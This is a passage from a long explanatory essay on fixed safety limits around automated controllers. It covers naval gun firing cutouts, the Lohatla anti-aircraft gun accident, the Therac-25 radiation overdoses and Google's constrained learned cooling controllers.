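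This was a reasonable compromise, because a cam that protected every rope and locker might have left some guns with little sky to shoot at. But it meant that even a cutout in perfect order did not guarantee that firing was safe for everyone on deck. The Bureau relied partly on drill, and on officers who knew what the cam didn't cover, to keep people safe.

### A second way to fire

On most guns of 6 inches and above, the cutout blocked only electrical firing. The crew could still fire by percussion, in which a mechanical blow sets off the primer. If the gun pointed into a danger zone, a light came on in the turret to warn them not to fire this way.

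With C again standing for the cutout's permission, the rule for these turrets was

*gun fires = (C and electrical firing) or percussion firing*

C now sits inside the bracket and applies to only one of the two routes. On the other route, the physical limit had given way to a warning light, which the crew could ignore. The light could also fail when they most needed it, because they would probably turn to percussion after an electrical fault, and the same fault might put out the light.

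The 5-inch/38 mount did not have this gap, because its cutout interrupted both electrical and percussion firing. The test procedure for such mounts includes a check that both cut out at the same angles. Like a firing cutout, a permission check in software limits only the actions that pass through it.

### Ships that hit themselves

Ships sometimes fired into their own superstructures. Naval Ordnance and Gunnery refers to "numerous casualties" from this and says all of them were preventable and due to negligence by the ships' crews. Either someone had cut the cam wrongly or misaligned it, or the mechanism had failed for lack of maintenance.

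A small misalignment could easily have had this effect. Suppose someone installs the cam for the deckhouse gun 2 degrees out of position. The gun then stops firing 2 degrees sooner than it needs to on one side of the deckhouse, which is only a nuisance, but fires 2 degrees too far on the other. At 50 feet, 2 degrees is 21 inches, so after subtracting the 5-inch clearance, the gun can still fire while pointing 16 inches inside the edge of the deckhouse.

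Neglect was dangerous partly because the cutout could fail without the crew noticing in ordinary use. In the 1946 design, a spring tended to close the firing switch, and the cutout had to push it open. If the follower broke or jammed low, the switch would stay closed and the gun would fire in every direction, including the forbidden ones. A broken wire in the same circuit would have stopped the gun from firing, so someone would have repaired it the same day.

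The Navy's explanation deserves some caution, because the chapter gives no ship names, dates or numbers, and the organisation that blamed the crews had also approved the mechanism and written the rules for using it. If many crews make the same few mistakes with a device, the device is probably too easy to get wrong. The Navy later relieved the crews of much of the work. According to *System Alignment*, staff at the Naval Surface Weapon Center came to compute the zones, make the cams and help install them. The chapter still blames crews for the accidents, but it says that the calculations are complicated and that preparing the cams takes a high degree of skill. It also calls for checking the cams before each firing.

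The causes that the Navy lists are faults in the map, the installation and the upkeep, not in the basic idea of the cutout. There is no report of a gun hitting its own bridge because a computer sent it an unusual order or because a gunner found a clever way to press the pedal.

### The Jarrett and the Missouri

A cutout protects the ship that carries it. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett hit the battleship USS Missouri. The Phalanx is a 20-mm gun that can automatically find and fire at incoming missiles using its own radar.

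According to the US Defense Department's short account in GulfLINK's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, the ships were off the Iraqi-occupied island of Faylakah when Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down. Missouri had launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material meant to draw missiles away. Jarrett was two to three miles off Missouri's port side with its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun fired a short burst at the chaff. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the ship. They had lost most of their energy, and all but one bounced off. The other went through thin metal and a guest berth, and nobody was hurt.

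*Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, an article on the defence news site TWZ, puts the event later in the day. In its account, Gloucester had already left when another British ship, HMS Exeter, mistook smoke on the shore for a sign of a missile launch. Missouri fired chaff, which came down between the two American ships, and Jarrett's gun locked on to it.

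The accounts also differ on whether anything was broken. GulfLINK calls the incident a malfunction, but chaff is designed to look like a target on radar, so a gun in automatic mode could have fired at it even if every part was working.

Either way, a zone fixed to Jarrett's own structure could not have prevented the hits. Missouri was about 890 feet long, so at two to three miles it filled only about 3 or 4 degrees of Jarrett's horizon, even broadside on. If Jarrett turned 10 degrees, Missouri's bearing from the gun would shift by 10 degrees, well outside any narrow zone drawn around its earlier position. Protecting Missouri would have required a zone that moved with it, and therefore reliable, continuous reports of its position. The Phalanx would then have depended on sensors and communications for its limit as well as for its targets.

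Something similar happened in 1996, when a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down a US Navy A-6 Intruder that was towing a practice target. According to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the crew were aiming at the aircraft instead of the target behind it. The sky was clear, and the gun fired 50 rounds a second.

Less dramatic cases are more common. The Naval Safety Center's *Afloat Weapons Negligent Discharges* reports nine near misses over three years in which US crews fired ships' weapons, from machine guns to 5-inch guns and a missile, by accident or in the wrong direction. In some cases, the crew had aimed correctly and then changed the direction at the last minute with a setting or command. Personnel error was the root cause of all nine, and the weapons "worked as designed". A cutout would have helped little if the wrong direction was out to sea,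 where the rounds could travel between 2 and 15 nautical miles.

### How modern mounts set their zones

Designers today can set zones where a weapon may not fire and zones where it may not even point, and many use both. In *Weapon Integrations on High Speed Craft*, Lea and Green (2025) take the stricter view that a remotely operated gun on a small, fast boat should never be able to aim at any part of the vessel. A mechanical hard stop enforces this, and a soft stop ahead of it keeps the weapon from hitting the hard stop.

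That brings back the restriction Halsey was trying to escape. It also puts nearby targets on the water out of reach if the boat's structure limits how far a gun can point downward. A gun 10 feet above the water can hit the surface no closer than about 57 feet away if it can point 10 degrees down, and no closer than about 190 feet if it can point only 3 degrees down. With the 3-degree limit, a 3-degree roll in the wrong direction brings the barrel level, and the shot passes over the target.

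Other gun systems also place a soft limit just inside a hard one. *MIL-F-85668(AS)*, a US military specification for a gun turret, sets the mechanical stops at 110 degrees to either side of straight ahead. An electrical limit turns off the drive at 109.5 degrees, so the turret should rarely hit the stops in normal use. On some naval mounts, the shape of a cam controls how quickly the drive slows as the gun approaches a zone where it may not point.

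A no-fire zone no longer needs a cam. *MIL-V-62347(AT)*, a specification for a vehicle-mounted launcher, defines the zone with a table of numbers, which sets the same kind of rule as a cam's metal profile. The launcher can fire straight ahead at any downward angle it can reach. Toward the rear, between 118 and 233 degrees, the interrupt must operate by the time the launcher has dropped to between 13 and 16 degrees below level.

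No-fire zones stored as numbers are easier to change than zones cut into a metal cam, which makes it practical to draw them around things other than one's own ship. A US patent application, *Firing Cutout Rapid Generation Aided by Machine Learning* (2023), proposes this for missile launchers. Developers would train an image classifier on the objects to protect in a particular region, such as oil platforms and large docked ships. Infrared cameras would then scan the scene in front of the launcher, and the software would draw a no-fire zone, with a safety margin, around every such object within the missile's reach. An operator could remove objects from the map on a touchscreen before it was loaded into the launcher's memory.

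According to the application, this is safer than relying on an operator alone, who may fail to notice something. The default is sensible, since the software protects every object it recognises unless a person deliberately removes it. But the map shows only what was there during the scan, so it would not include a boat that arrived later. In the application's example, the operator deletes a small boat from the map because it is only there temporarily.

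The proposal also uses a learned component for protection, to draw the map of where the launcher may fire. Once stored, the map is as fixed as a steel cam, and the launcher can apply it without further input from the software that drew it. But the map's accuracy still depends on that software's training. If the classifier and the operator both overlook an oil platform, the stored map will include the platform in the area where the launcher may fire.

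## The Lohatla gun accident of 2007: a mechanical restraint that failed

A fixed limit protects people only while the parts that enforce it work. On 12 October 2007, during a training exercise at Lohatla in South Africa's Northern Cape, an anti-aircraft gun that should have stayed locked in one direction swung round and fired along a row of other guns, killing nine soldiers. The army's board of inquiry and the police both concluded that the cause was mechanical, although early press reports had blamed the gun's computer.

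### Eight guns in a row

Defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota gave the official account in a statement to the National Assembly, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). 101 Battery was firing live ammunition for the first time in the exercise. It had eight twin-barrelled 35-mm guns, each with a crew of four, placed 20 metres apart and all facing the same way. The targets were on the ground, 1,500 to 2,000 metres away.

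The guns had two modes. In electric mode, the barrels could move only within preset computerised boundaries. In manual mode, the crew aimed the gun and then clamped the barrel so that it "should not move from side to side", according to the minister, quoted in Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). All eight guns were in manual mode that morning.

At least in Lekota's description, choosing manual mode replaced the computerised boundaries with the clamp, so a gun in that mode had no other limit if its clamp failed.

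Soon after firing began, the gun at the far right of the row had a stoppage. Technicians repaired it while the other guns kept firing, which was normal drill. When its crew resumed, the gun swung completely to the left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 rounds in under a second. Lekota reported 15 people injured, besides the nine deaths.

Such a short burst could do so much harm because of how the guns were laid out. The row was 140 metres long, and a gun at its right-hand end would point straight down it after turning 90 degrees to the left. Lekota told parliament that the burst hit members of every crew to the left and struck them all from the right.

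### Conflicting accounts

Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007) gave a very different account in the first newspaper report, *9 killed in army horror*. They described a gun that spun through 360 degrees and sprayed hundreds of shells until it had emptied two 250-round magazines. They wrote that an officer tried to shut it down, but a "computer gremlin had taken over". Lekota gave the magazine capacity as 137 rounds, so the gun could not have held the 500 rounds they described. Two barrels would also have needed about 27 seconds to fire that many.

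The later accounts are closer to each other, but their figures don't fit the gun either. Each barrel fires about 550 rounds a minute.

| Account | Rounds | Duration | Implied rate (rounds per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lekota's written statement | 15 to 20 | Under 1 second | More than 900 |
| Mail & Guardian, reporting the same statement | 15 to 20 | 1/8 second | 7,200 to 9,600 |
| ITWeb, a technology news site, in January 2008 | 8 | 2 seconds | 240 |

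At 550 rounds a minute, 15 to 20 rounds take about two seconds and eight rounds take a little under one. Someone may have matched a round count with the wrong time. Either way, the burst was short, and the story that the gun fired out of control for half a minute is almost certainly wrong.

Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades for the army's air-defence artillery in the 1990s, was a more serious advocate of the software theory. He told ITWeb that he could not believe the fault was purely mechanical. He said he had seen a gun go out of control several times during firing trials. Once, it knocked down two steel poles that the testers had roped together to stop it from swinging. He also said that the manufacturer, Oerlikon, had warned that the gun was not designed for fully automatic control. If his memory is right, this type of gun had moved without command before,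 but that does not establish whether software caused the movement at Lohatla.

Other specialists doubted from the start that software was to blame. Jim O'Halloran of *Jane's Land-Based Air Defence*, quoted in Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007), thought a jammed shell had set off other ammunition and sent the turret spinning. He called it "a very tragic accident" but "not a robot gone out of control". He was right that the cause was mechanical, but the board later traced it to a different part.

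### What broke

The board of inquiry, led by retired major general Johan Jooste, reported in January 2008. According to Semono's news report *Lekota* (2008), the board found that the interface between gun 124's hand-motor actuator selector lever and its traverse gearbox had broken. This gearbox turns the gun from side to side. The lever's name suggests that it switched the gearbox between a hand crank and a motor.

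If so, the break could have let the gun swing in at least two ways. The lever might have stood at "hand" while the gearbox stayed connected to the motor, which then drove the gun round. Or the gearbox might have lost its connection to both the motor and the hand drive, so that nothing resisted the sideways push from a single barrel's recoil. The findings Lekota announced do not establish which happened, or how the broken interface was related to the clamp. Kirsten (2008), in *Accident investigation*, a conference poster from South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), confirms that the board set up a technical committee to investigate the failure, but the poster's abstract does not explain how the failure happened.

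The board also found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. Army Technology, a trade news site, identifies them as spring pins, small and slightly flexible pins that grip the sides of a hole and hold two parts together. The technical committee learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country. Lekota said that the manufacturer had not told South Africa about this failure or explained how to correct the fault and maintain the pins.

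These findings warrant caution because the army was investigating itself and the manufacturer's account is missing. In January 2008 the minister's spokesman thought the full report was unlikely to be released, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). It was still unpublished under a later minister, when Pieter Groenewald, an opposition MP, demanded its release in Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*.

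But the police investigated separately and also found a mechanical fault. The soldiers' union, which had no reason to protect the army, also accepted that conclusion. It argued in Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007) that the police finding confirmed its concerns about the guns' age and maintenance.

### The missing end-stops

Both investigations cleared the people involved of negligence, but Young disagreed. By January he was concentrating less on software and more on the gun's end-stops, which would have confined it to a chosen arc. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reports Young's view that the stops seemed not to have been in place. Young said they would have halted the swing and disconnected the mounting's electrical and hydraulic systems. Groenewald similarly said that, besides the pin that broke, the gun had fixed safety pins to limit its firing area.

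Neither man was on the board, and Young was relying on the information available to him at the time. But the geometry supports their view that a stop would hardly have limited the exercise. With a stop 30 degrees left of straight ahead, the gun could still have reached targets more than 850 metres to that side at a forward distance of 1,500 metres. At that stop, the barrels would still have been 60 degrees away from the nearest crew.

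A firing cutout could also have helped if it had tracked the gun's actual position. The crew had aimed correctly, so a cutout that checked only the intended aim would not have detected a problem.

### Faults that stay hidden

A latent failure is a fault in a protective device that stays hidden until someone needs the device or tests it. A jammed follower in a naval firing cutout could be one. The sheared pins seem to have been latent failures too, since the reports mention them only as something the inquiry discovered.

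Such a fault can go unnoticed through a lot of ordinary use. If the eight guns in the row had been a random sample of the 48, the chance that at least one had a sheared pin would have been about 87 percent. Yet two days before the accident, another battery had done the same exercise, and each of its eight guns fired between 500 and 800 rounds successfully. Firing may put little load on a part that matters only when something tries to turn the mount.

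Engineers usually reason about this using IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety systems that use electrical, electronic or programmable parts. The standard does not cover a spring pin alone, but engineers apply the same arithmetic to valves and other mechanical components.

The standard separates failures that leave a system safe from dangerous ones, which stop it from protecting anyone. It divides the dangerous failures into those that automatic diagnostics detect and those they miss. Finding the missed ones requires a proof test, a periodic check for hidden faults so that technicians can repair them. The voltmeter check on the US Navy's firing cutouts was a proof test in this sense.

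For a device that is seldom needed, the usual measure is the average probability of failure on demand: the chance that the device is already broken at the moment when it has to work. For a single part that fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that it has broken by time t after the last test is

*1 − exp(−λt)*

Averaged over a test interval of length T, this becomes

*1 − (1 − exp(−λT)) / (λT)*

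which is close to λT / 2 when λT is small. The approximation has a simple explanation. A part that breaks at a random moment between two tests stays broken, on average, for half the interval.

### An estimate for the pins

The count of ten in 48 allows a rough calculation. Assume that all 48 guns were in service from 1991, when the army commissioned them, until 2007, and that nobody checked or replaced a pin in those 16 years. Assume also that an intact pin was equally likely to break in any year. Then

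*10 / 48 = 1 − exp(−16λ)*

and λ is about 0.015 failures per gun-year. Dividing ten failures by 768 gun-years gives a slightly lower figure, 0.013, because it goes on counting guns whose pins have already broken.

With that rate, the chance that a pin is already broken depends heavily on how often someone looks.

| Proof test | Average chance that the pin is already broken | Band in IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
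| None in 16 years | 11% | Too high for any level |
| Every 4 years | 2.9% | Level 1 (1% to 10%) |
| Every year | 0.7% | Level 2 (0.1% to 1%) |
| Every month | 0.06% | Level 3 (0.01% to 0.1%) |

The levels are the standard's safety integrity levels, which run from 1 to 4. The last column only gives a sense of scale, because a real system has to meet other requirements besides the probability. The pin is the same in every row, but a yearly check makes it about 15 times less likely to be broken when someone needs it.

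The constant rate is the weakest assumption, since metal parts often fail more frequently as they age. If the rate had risen steadily from zero and still produced ten broken pins by 2007, the average chance of a broken pin over the 16 years would fall to about 7 percent. But by the end the pins would have been breaking at twice the estimated rate, and a yearly test would then have left an average chance of about 1.4 percent. Ten failures is also a small sample, so the true rate could easily be half the estimate or nearly twice it.

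Tests also miss some breaks. A technician who pushes gently on the barrel might not notice a cracked pin that would give way under recoil. If a yearly test finds nine breaks in ten and the rest stay hidden for the full 16 years, the average rises from 0.7 percent to about 1.8 percent, and the missed breaks account for most of the risk.

A broken pin does no harm until something pushes the gun round while it is firing, so none of these percentages is the chance of an accident. They also cannot show that a yearly test would have prevented this one. The pin on gun 124 may have been broken for years, or it may have sheared that morning, during or just after the repair. If it sheared that morning, the useful test would have been one after the repair, before the crew reloaded.

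The army stopped firing all its 35-mm anti-aircraft guns until it knew the cause, according to a parliamentary reply on the website People's Assembly. The board then recommended that the guns be inspected and maintained before they were used again for training, and that this training be done without live ammunition. It also called for a safer design and new operational tests before the army accepted the guns back, Semono reports.

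### Adding a second limit

A working end-stop would have been a second safeguard. Suppose, for illustration, that the stop failed as often as the pin and independently of it. With no testing for 16 years, the average chance of finding both broken would be about 1.5 percent, compared with 11 percent for the pin alone. Yearly tests of both would reduce the chance of finding both broken to about 0.007 percent.

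It is hard to make the two parts independent, though, because the same technician may skip both checks or the same rough handling may damage both parts. IEC 61508 accounts for such common-cause failures. If one failure in ten breaks both parts together, the figure with yearly tests rises from 0.007 percent to about 0.08 percent, and almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause.

This arithmetic also doesn't cover a stop that nobody fitted. The standard treats mistakes in design, installation and procedure as systematic failures, which have no steady rate and must be prevented by other means. The Navy's miscut cams are also systematic failures, because they had the wrong profile from the start.

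A clamp or an end-stop, like a cutout cam, works without judging whether a command is sensible, but it still depends on its physical condition. The same is true of a permission check in software. Its code does not wear out, but the computer that runs it can stop, and an update can disconnect the check without anyone noticing. The equivalent of a proof test is to send a forbidden command in safe conditions and see whether the check blocks it.

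## The Therac-25 radiation machine: similar software with and without hardware interlocks

At Lohatla, a mechanical restraint broke, whereas the designers of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, left out many of the usual hardware safeguards and relied on software instead. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. The earlier Therac-20, which kept its hardware safeguards, had at least one of the same software faults, but the fault blew fuses and hurt nobody.

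*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the most detailed account, and is based mainly on lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators. Leveson and Turner could learn little about how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had developed the software. Their explanation of the fault behind two of the overdoses follows one that AECL gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

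### Two kinds of beam

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a narrow, intense beam. In electron mode, used for tumours near the surface, scanning magnets spread the beam to a safe intensity before it reached the patient. In X-ray mode, used for deeper tumours, the beam struck a target that gave off X-rays, and a cone-shaped flattener made them uniform across the treatment area. The flattener absorbed so much radiation that X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current of electron mode.

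A rotating turntable carried the equipment for both modes. In its third position, called field light, a mirror and a lamp showed the operator where the beam would fall. The danger was that the machine could use the X-ray current with the turntable in the wrong position.

| Turntable position | Low current (electron mode) | High current (X-ray mode) |
|---|---|---|
| Electron: scanning magnets | Normal treatment | Massive overdose |
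| X-ray: target and flattener | Too weak to treat | Normal treatment |
| Field light: mirror | No beam should be on | Massive overdose |

AECL and a French company, CGR, had made the Therac-20 by adding a computer to a machine that hospitals already used without one. It kept its mechanical interlocks and its independent circuits for monitoring the scanning of the electron beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and chose not to duplicate all this hardware. Three small switches still sensed the turntable's position, but they only reported it to the computer. In outline,

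*Therac-20: beam on = software permits and hardware permits*

*Therac-25: beam on = software permits*

The second line is a simplification, since the Therac-25 did have an interlock system that cut the power after some hardware malfunctions. But it depended largely on software for the turntable and the scanning.

### Six overdoses

A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it. The doses below fell on smaller areas of the body.

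| Date and place | Prescribed (rads) | Estimated (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | Not given | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | Not given | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Not given | No figure, but much less than in 1987 | Survived with scarring and minor disability |
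| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 180 | 16,500 to 25,000 | Died of complications after five months |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Not given | About 25,000 when AECL reproduced the fault | Died after three weeks |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 86 | 8,000 to 10,000 | Already terminally ill; died in April of complications |

Where the prescribed dose is known, the patient received roughly 90 to 140 times that amount. The estimates are uncertain because the dose varied greatly when different clinics simulated the faults.

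Leveson and Turner could trace only three of the six overdoses to particular software faults: both at Tyler and the second at Yakima. An FDA official thought the Hamilton overdose probably had the same cause as the second one at Yakima.

### An edit within eight seconds

The operator at Tyler sometimes typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, because most of her patients had X-ray treatment. The overdoses happened when she corrected this mistake quickly.

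1. She typed "x", pressed return through the remaining entries and reached the command line at the bottom of the screen. The software recorded that data entry was complete.
2. One routine looked up the beam settings for X-ray mode and began setting the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
3. She moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line before the eight seconds had passed.
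4. The routine was supposed to watch for edits while it set the magnets. But it cleared the flag that told it to do so after the first magnet, so it missed the change and kept the X-ray settings.
5. A separate routine read the new entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.

The software apparently did not check that the beam settings matched the turntable's position. The screen showed the corrected entry and the message "beam ready", and the operator turned the beam on.

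The beam was dangerous because it had a high current and the scanning magnets were not spreading it. The turntable was in a permitted position, so a switch that checked only its position would not have helped. A circuit that monitored the scanning, as the Therac-20's did, could detect the problem without any information about what the operator had typed.

The Therac-25's dose monitor read too low because its ion chambers, which measure radiation by the electric charge it releases, saturated under the intense beam. At the first Tyler overdose, the display showed 6 units delivered out of 202. As with the Mark 1 gunnery computer, a saturated reading looked like an ordinary one. The console reported "Malfunction 54" and a low-priority pause, so the operator pressed "P" to proceed, and the machine irradiated the patient again. Such pauses were routine. At another clinic, the machine stopped for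 supposed low doses about 40 times on some days.

### A check that the software skipped

The software had a check on the turntable's position, but the check failed to run at Yakima in January 1987. While the machine prepared for treatment, a setup routine ran several hundred times, each time adding 1 to a one-byte variable. A second routine checked the turntable only if the variable was not zero. A byte can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the second routine skipped the check.

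The operator had put the turntable in the field-light position to line up the patient. Just as the variable reached zero, he gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable to the X-ray position. The software turned on the full beam with the mirror still in its path. The console showed no dose, and the machine paused after five or six seconds, but the beam came on again when he pressed "P".

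The software started its tasks every tenth of a second. If the setup routine ran once each time, the variable returned to zero about every 26 seconds, and a command given at a random moment would coincide with a zero about once in 256 times. But the Therac-25's software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book on system safety. At one in 256, there would have been dozens of overdoses by then, so the overdoses probably required other conditions too. Ordinary testing was unlikely to find a fault that rare. AECL's repair was to make the routine set the variable to a fixed nonzero number instead of adding 1.

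A separate interlock would have needed to check only whether the turntable was in position for treatment. A switch on the turntable, wired directly into the beam circuit, would have kept the beam off when the turntable was out of position, whatever value the variable held.

AECL had already turned down requests for an independent position sensor. A consultant hired after the Hamilton overdose recommended one in September 1985, and the Canadian regulator asked for one in November. AECL instead improved the existing switches and the software that read them, and told hospitals in a letter that the changes made the machine at least five orders of magnitude (100,000 times) safer. The physicist at Yakima later cited that letter to explain why the staff had not suspected the machine after their first patient's injury.

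### Independent of the software, but not of the turntable

It is doubtful that the changes AECL had already planned because of the Tyler accidents would have prevented the 1987 overdose, although its quality assurance manager said they would have. One change was a hardware circuit that would stop the beam after a single pulse above a set strength, whereas the existing protection required three high readings, which took 0.3 seconds. But the new circuit relied on ion chambers mounted on the turntable, and in the field-light position no chamber was in the beam, so the circuit would probably have detected nothing.

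Another planned change required a full reset after any fault in the dose readings. That might have prevented the second exposure and so halved the dose.

In February 1987, the FDA told AECL that the turntable needed a hardware interlock as well, and asked it to advise hospitals to stop routine treatment until the machines had been corrected. AECL's final plan, in July, included a separate turntable sensor, a block on the beam in the field-light position, and an interlock to ensure that the target and flattener were in place for X-rays. A clinic in Halifax had meanwhile fitted its own extra ion chamber in a fixed position, which should have allowed it to measure the beam wherever the turntable stood.

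### Blown fuses in Chicago

Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago's radiation therapy centre, discovered the Therac-20's version of the fault after he heard about Tyler and wondered whether the same error could occur on his machine. At first he could not reproduce it.

Borger's centre used its Therac-20 to teach students. Fuses had been blowing and circuit breakers tripping ever since the machine arrived, sometimes three times a week when a new class began, and then not at all for months. Borger realised that new students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. By experimenting, he found that certain sequences of edits coincided with the blown fuses, and he traced these to the same software error as at Tyler. On the Therac-20, the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on when the error occurred.

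The Therac-20 and Therac-25 generated their beams differently and served different hospitals, so the lack of injuries on the Therac-20 would be weak evidence by itself. Borger's work is much stronger evidence because it connects a particular software error to a particular circuit that stopped the beam. The circuit's designers only had to identify a physical condition in which the beam was dangerous, and did not need to know about the error.

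The evidence covers only the Tyler fault, however. Leveson and Turner do not report that anyone found the Yakima counter error in the Therac-20.

### How the interlock hid the fault

The circuits that protected the Therac-20's patients also made its software look better than it was. When AECL developed the Therac-25, its engineers reused Therac-20 routines for electron mode. The company's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the reuse until someone found the Tyler error in the Therac-20.

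AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, partly because, it said, use in the field had already reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without explaining the figure. If the field record included the Therac-20, it was partly due to that machine's hardware interlocks, which the Therac-25 largely lacked. Looking back on the case 30 years later, Leveson (2017) argues in *The Therac-25* that the safety of software always depends on the system it controls.

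Each blown fuse was a sign of the fault. But a fuse does not record why it blew, and for years people replaced the fuses without finding the cause. Leveson and Turner recommend that companies log and investigate any hint of a problem that could lead to an accident. That would include the times when an interlock worked.

Frequent trips also affect how far anyone can rely on the interlock. Yearly tests, as in the Lohatla estimate, suit a device that is seldom needed, but at three trips a week the interlock is needed every two or three days on average. If the Therac-20's circuit had failed unnoticed in one of those weeks, the software fault would probably have turned on a dangerous beam within days.

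### What carries over to learned controllers

A programmer wrote the Therac-25's control software by hand, so once investigators had found the errors, AECL could repair particular lines of code. A neural network that chooses a bad action usually has no single line to repair.

The case for an independent limit does not depend on that difference. In a later safety analysis, a consultant inspected the Therac-25's code for beam scanning and energy selection and found no way for it to go wrong. AECL nevertheless concluded that the code was too complex for the inspection to provide much confidence, and added interlocks for both functions that did not rely on the computer. Engineers who use a learned policy similarly cannot get much confidence from inspecting it.

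Fixed limits can hide faults in learned policies too. If a policy has run safely behind a limit, the limit may be the reason, so engineers need to know how often it took effect before they remove it or move the policy to another machine. Training behind the limit could make the problem worse, because a policy whose mistakes are silently corrected may not learn to avoid them. The Therac-20's software, by contrast, stayed the same however many fuses it blew.

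## Google's cooling controllers: fixed operating limits around a learned controller

AECL added most of the Therac-25's independent limits only after patients had died. Google planned its limits from the start when it let neural networks control the cooling in several of its data centres. It later helped test a similar controller in commercial buildings, where the engineers could guarantee limits on the controller's commands but not on the resulting temperatures.

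### The 2018 system

From 2016, a neural network had recommended cooling settings that Google's operators checked and applied by hand. The operators found this too much work and asked whether the system could apply the settings itself. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the result, which repeated the same steps every five minutes:

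1. The system took a snapshot of readings from thousands of sensors and sent it to software in the cloud.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discarded actions that broke the operators' safety constraints or whose predicted effects were too uncertain. From the rest, it chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use.
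4. The local control system at the data centre checked the chosen action against its own constraints before carrying it out.

If the system broke a constraint anyway, control switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also end AI control at any time, which returned the plant to its conventional rules.

The local check ran separately from the cloud software, so it should still have worked if that software had a fault. But people wrote both sets of constraints, and a dangerous action could pass both checks if neither set covered it. Gamble and Gao do not list the constraints, so it is unclear how many applied to commands and how many to temperatures.

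Google reports average energy savings of about 30 percent, up from 12 percent at launch nine months earlier. These savings are measured against the data centres' performance before AI control, so other changes over the same period might explain part of the gain. Google chose to give up some savings by keeping the controller within a narrow operating range.

### Trials in two commercial buildings

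*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a better-controlled comparison. Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions that earn a high score, and here the score rose when the plant used less energy. Google and its AI company DeepMind worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. They tested their controller, BCOOLER, on a university's cooling plant and on a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

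Both sites had chiller plants, which cool water and pump it through the building to absorb heat from the air. Every five minutes, BCOOLER used 50 sensor readings to choose 12 settings, such as water temperatures, pump flow and the number of chillers to run.

Each test lasted three months. BCOOLER and Trane's conventional rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the mixed-use building. Trane had tuned its controller beforehand, so the savings compared with an ordinary plant might have been larger.

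Work on learned cooling control has continued, but the best evidence of its use in commercial buildings is still limited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) relies on these two trials and describes them as field experiments, not a broad rollout. The survey does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues call its algorithm similar to theirs. The label matters little for operating limits, because in both systems trained networks predicted the effects of possible actions, and ordinary code rejected some of those actions and chose from the rest.

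### Limits on commands

The simplest limit on a command is clipping, which forces a value into an allowed range. In symbols,

*clipped command = min(max(command, lowest allowed), highest allowed)*

At one of the two sites, the chillers' water temperature had to be between 40 and 52°F. If a learned controller commanded 60°F, clipping would lower the command to 52°F. The value would saturate at the limit, as in the Mark 1 gunnery computer.

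A rate limit protects equipment from abrupt changes by restricting how much a command can change at each step. If the largest allowed step is 2 degrees every five minutes, a change from 44 to 52°F takes 20 minutes, even if the controller outputs 52°F at once.

Clipping one setting leaves the others unchanged, even though the controller may have chosen all the settings to work together. BCOOLER avoided this problem by generating only commands that obeyed the rules, up to 100,000 at each step, and choosing one of them. The building management system also had its own safety checks and could modify a command before passing it to the equipment.

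BCOOLER had 59 constraints on its commands. The software could check each command directly against them, without predicting what the plant would do. Luo and colleagues could therefore guarantee that BCOOLER would never recommend a command that broke them. This is an output bound, and it held however badly the neural networks had learned.

Training could not change the limits, but the system still depended on people writing the right rules. The facility managers had never had to write down their constraints so exactly, and some combinations of constraints left no permitted command, in which case BCOOLER returned control to the conventional controller. The researchers also found that the conventional controller sometimes took actions that were forbidden to BCOOLER, and they worked with Trane to relax those constraints.

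### Why command limits do not bound temperature

Even a perfectly enforced command limit can allow a room to overheat. The temperature of a room depends on the balance between heat and cooling:

*temperature change per second = (heat − cooling) / heat capacity*

Suppose the servers in a room give off 500 kW of heat, and warming the room by 1°C takes 10 megajoules (MJ). The permitted range for cooling is 200 to 600 kW, and the learned controller selects 400 kW. That leaves 100 kW of excess heat, or 6 MJ a minute, so the room warms by 0.6°C a minute. If the controller acts every five minutes, the room warms by 3°C before the next decision. If cooling stays at 400 kW for ten minutes, it warms by 6°C.

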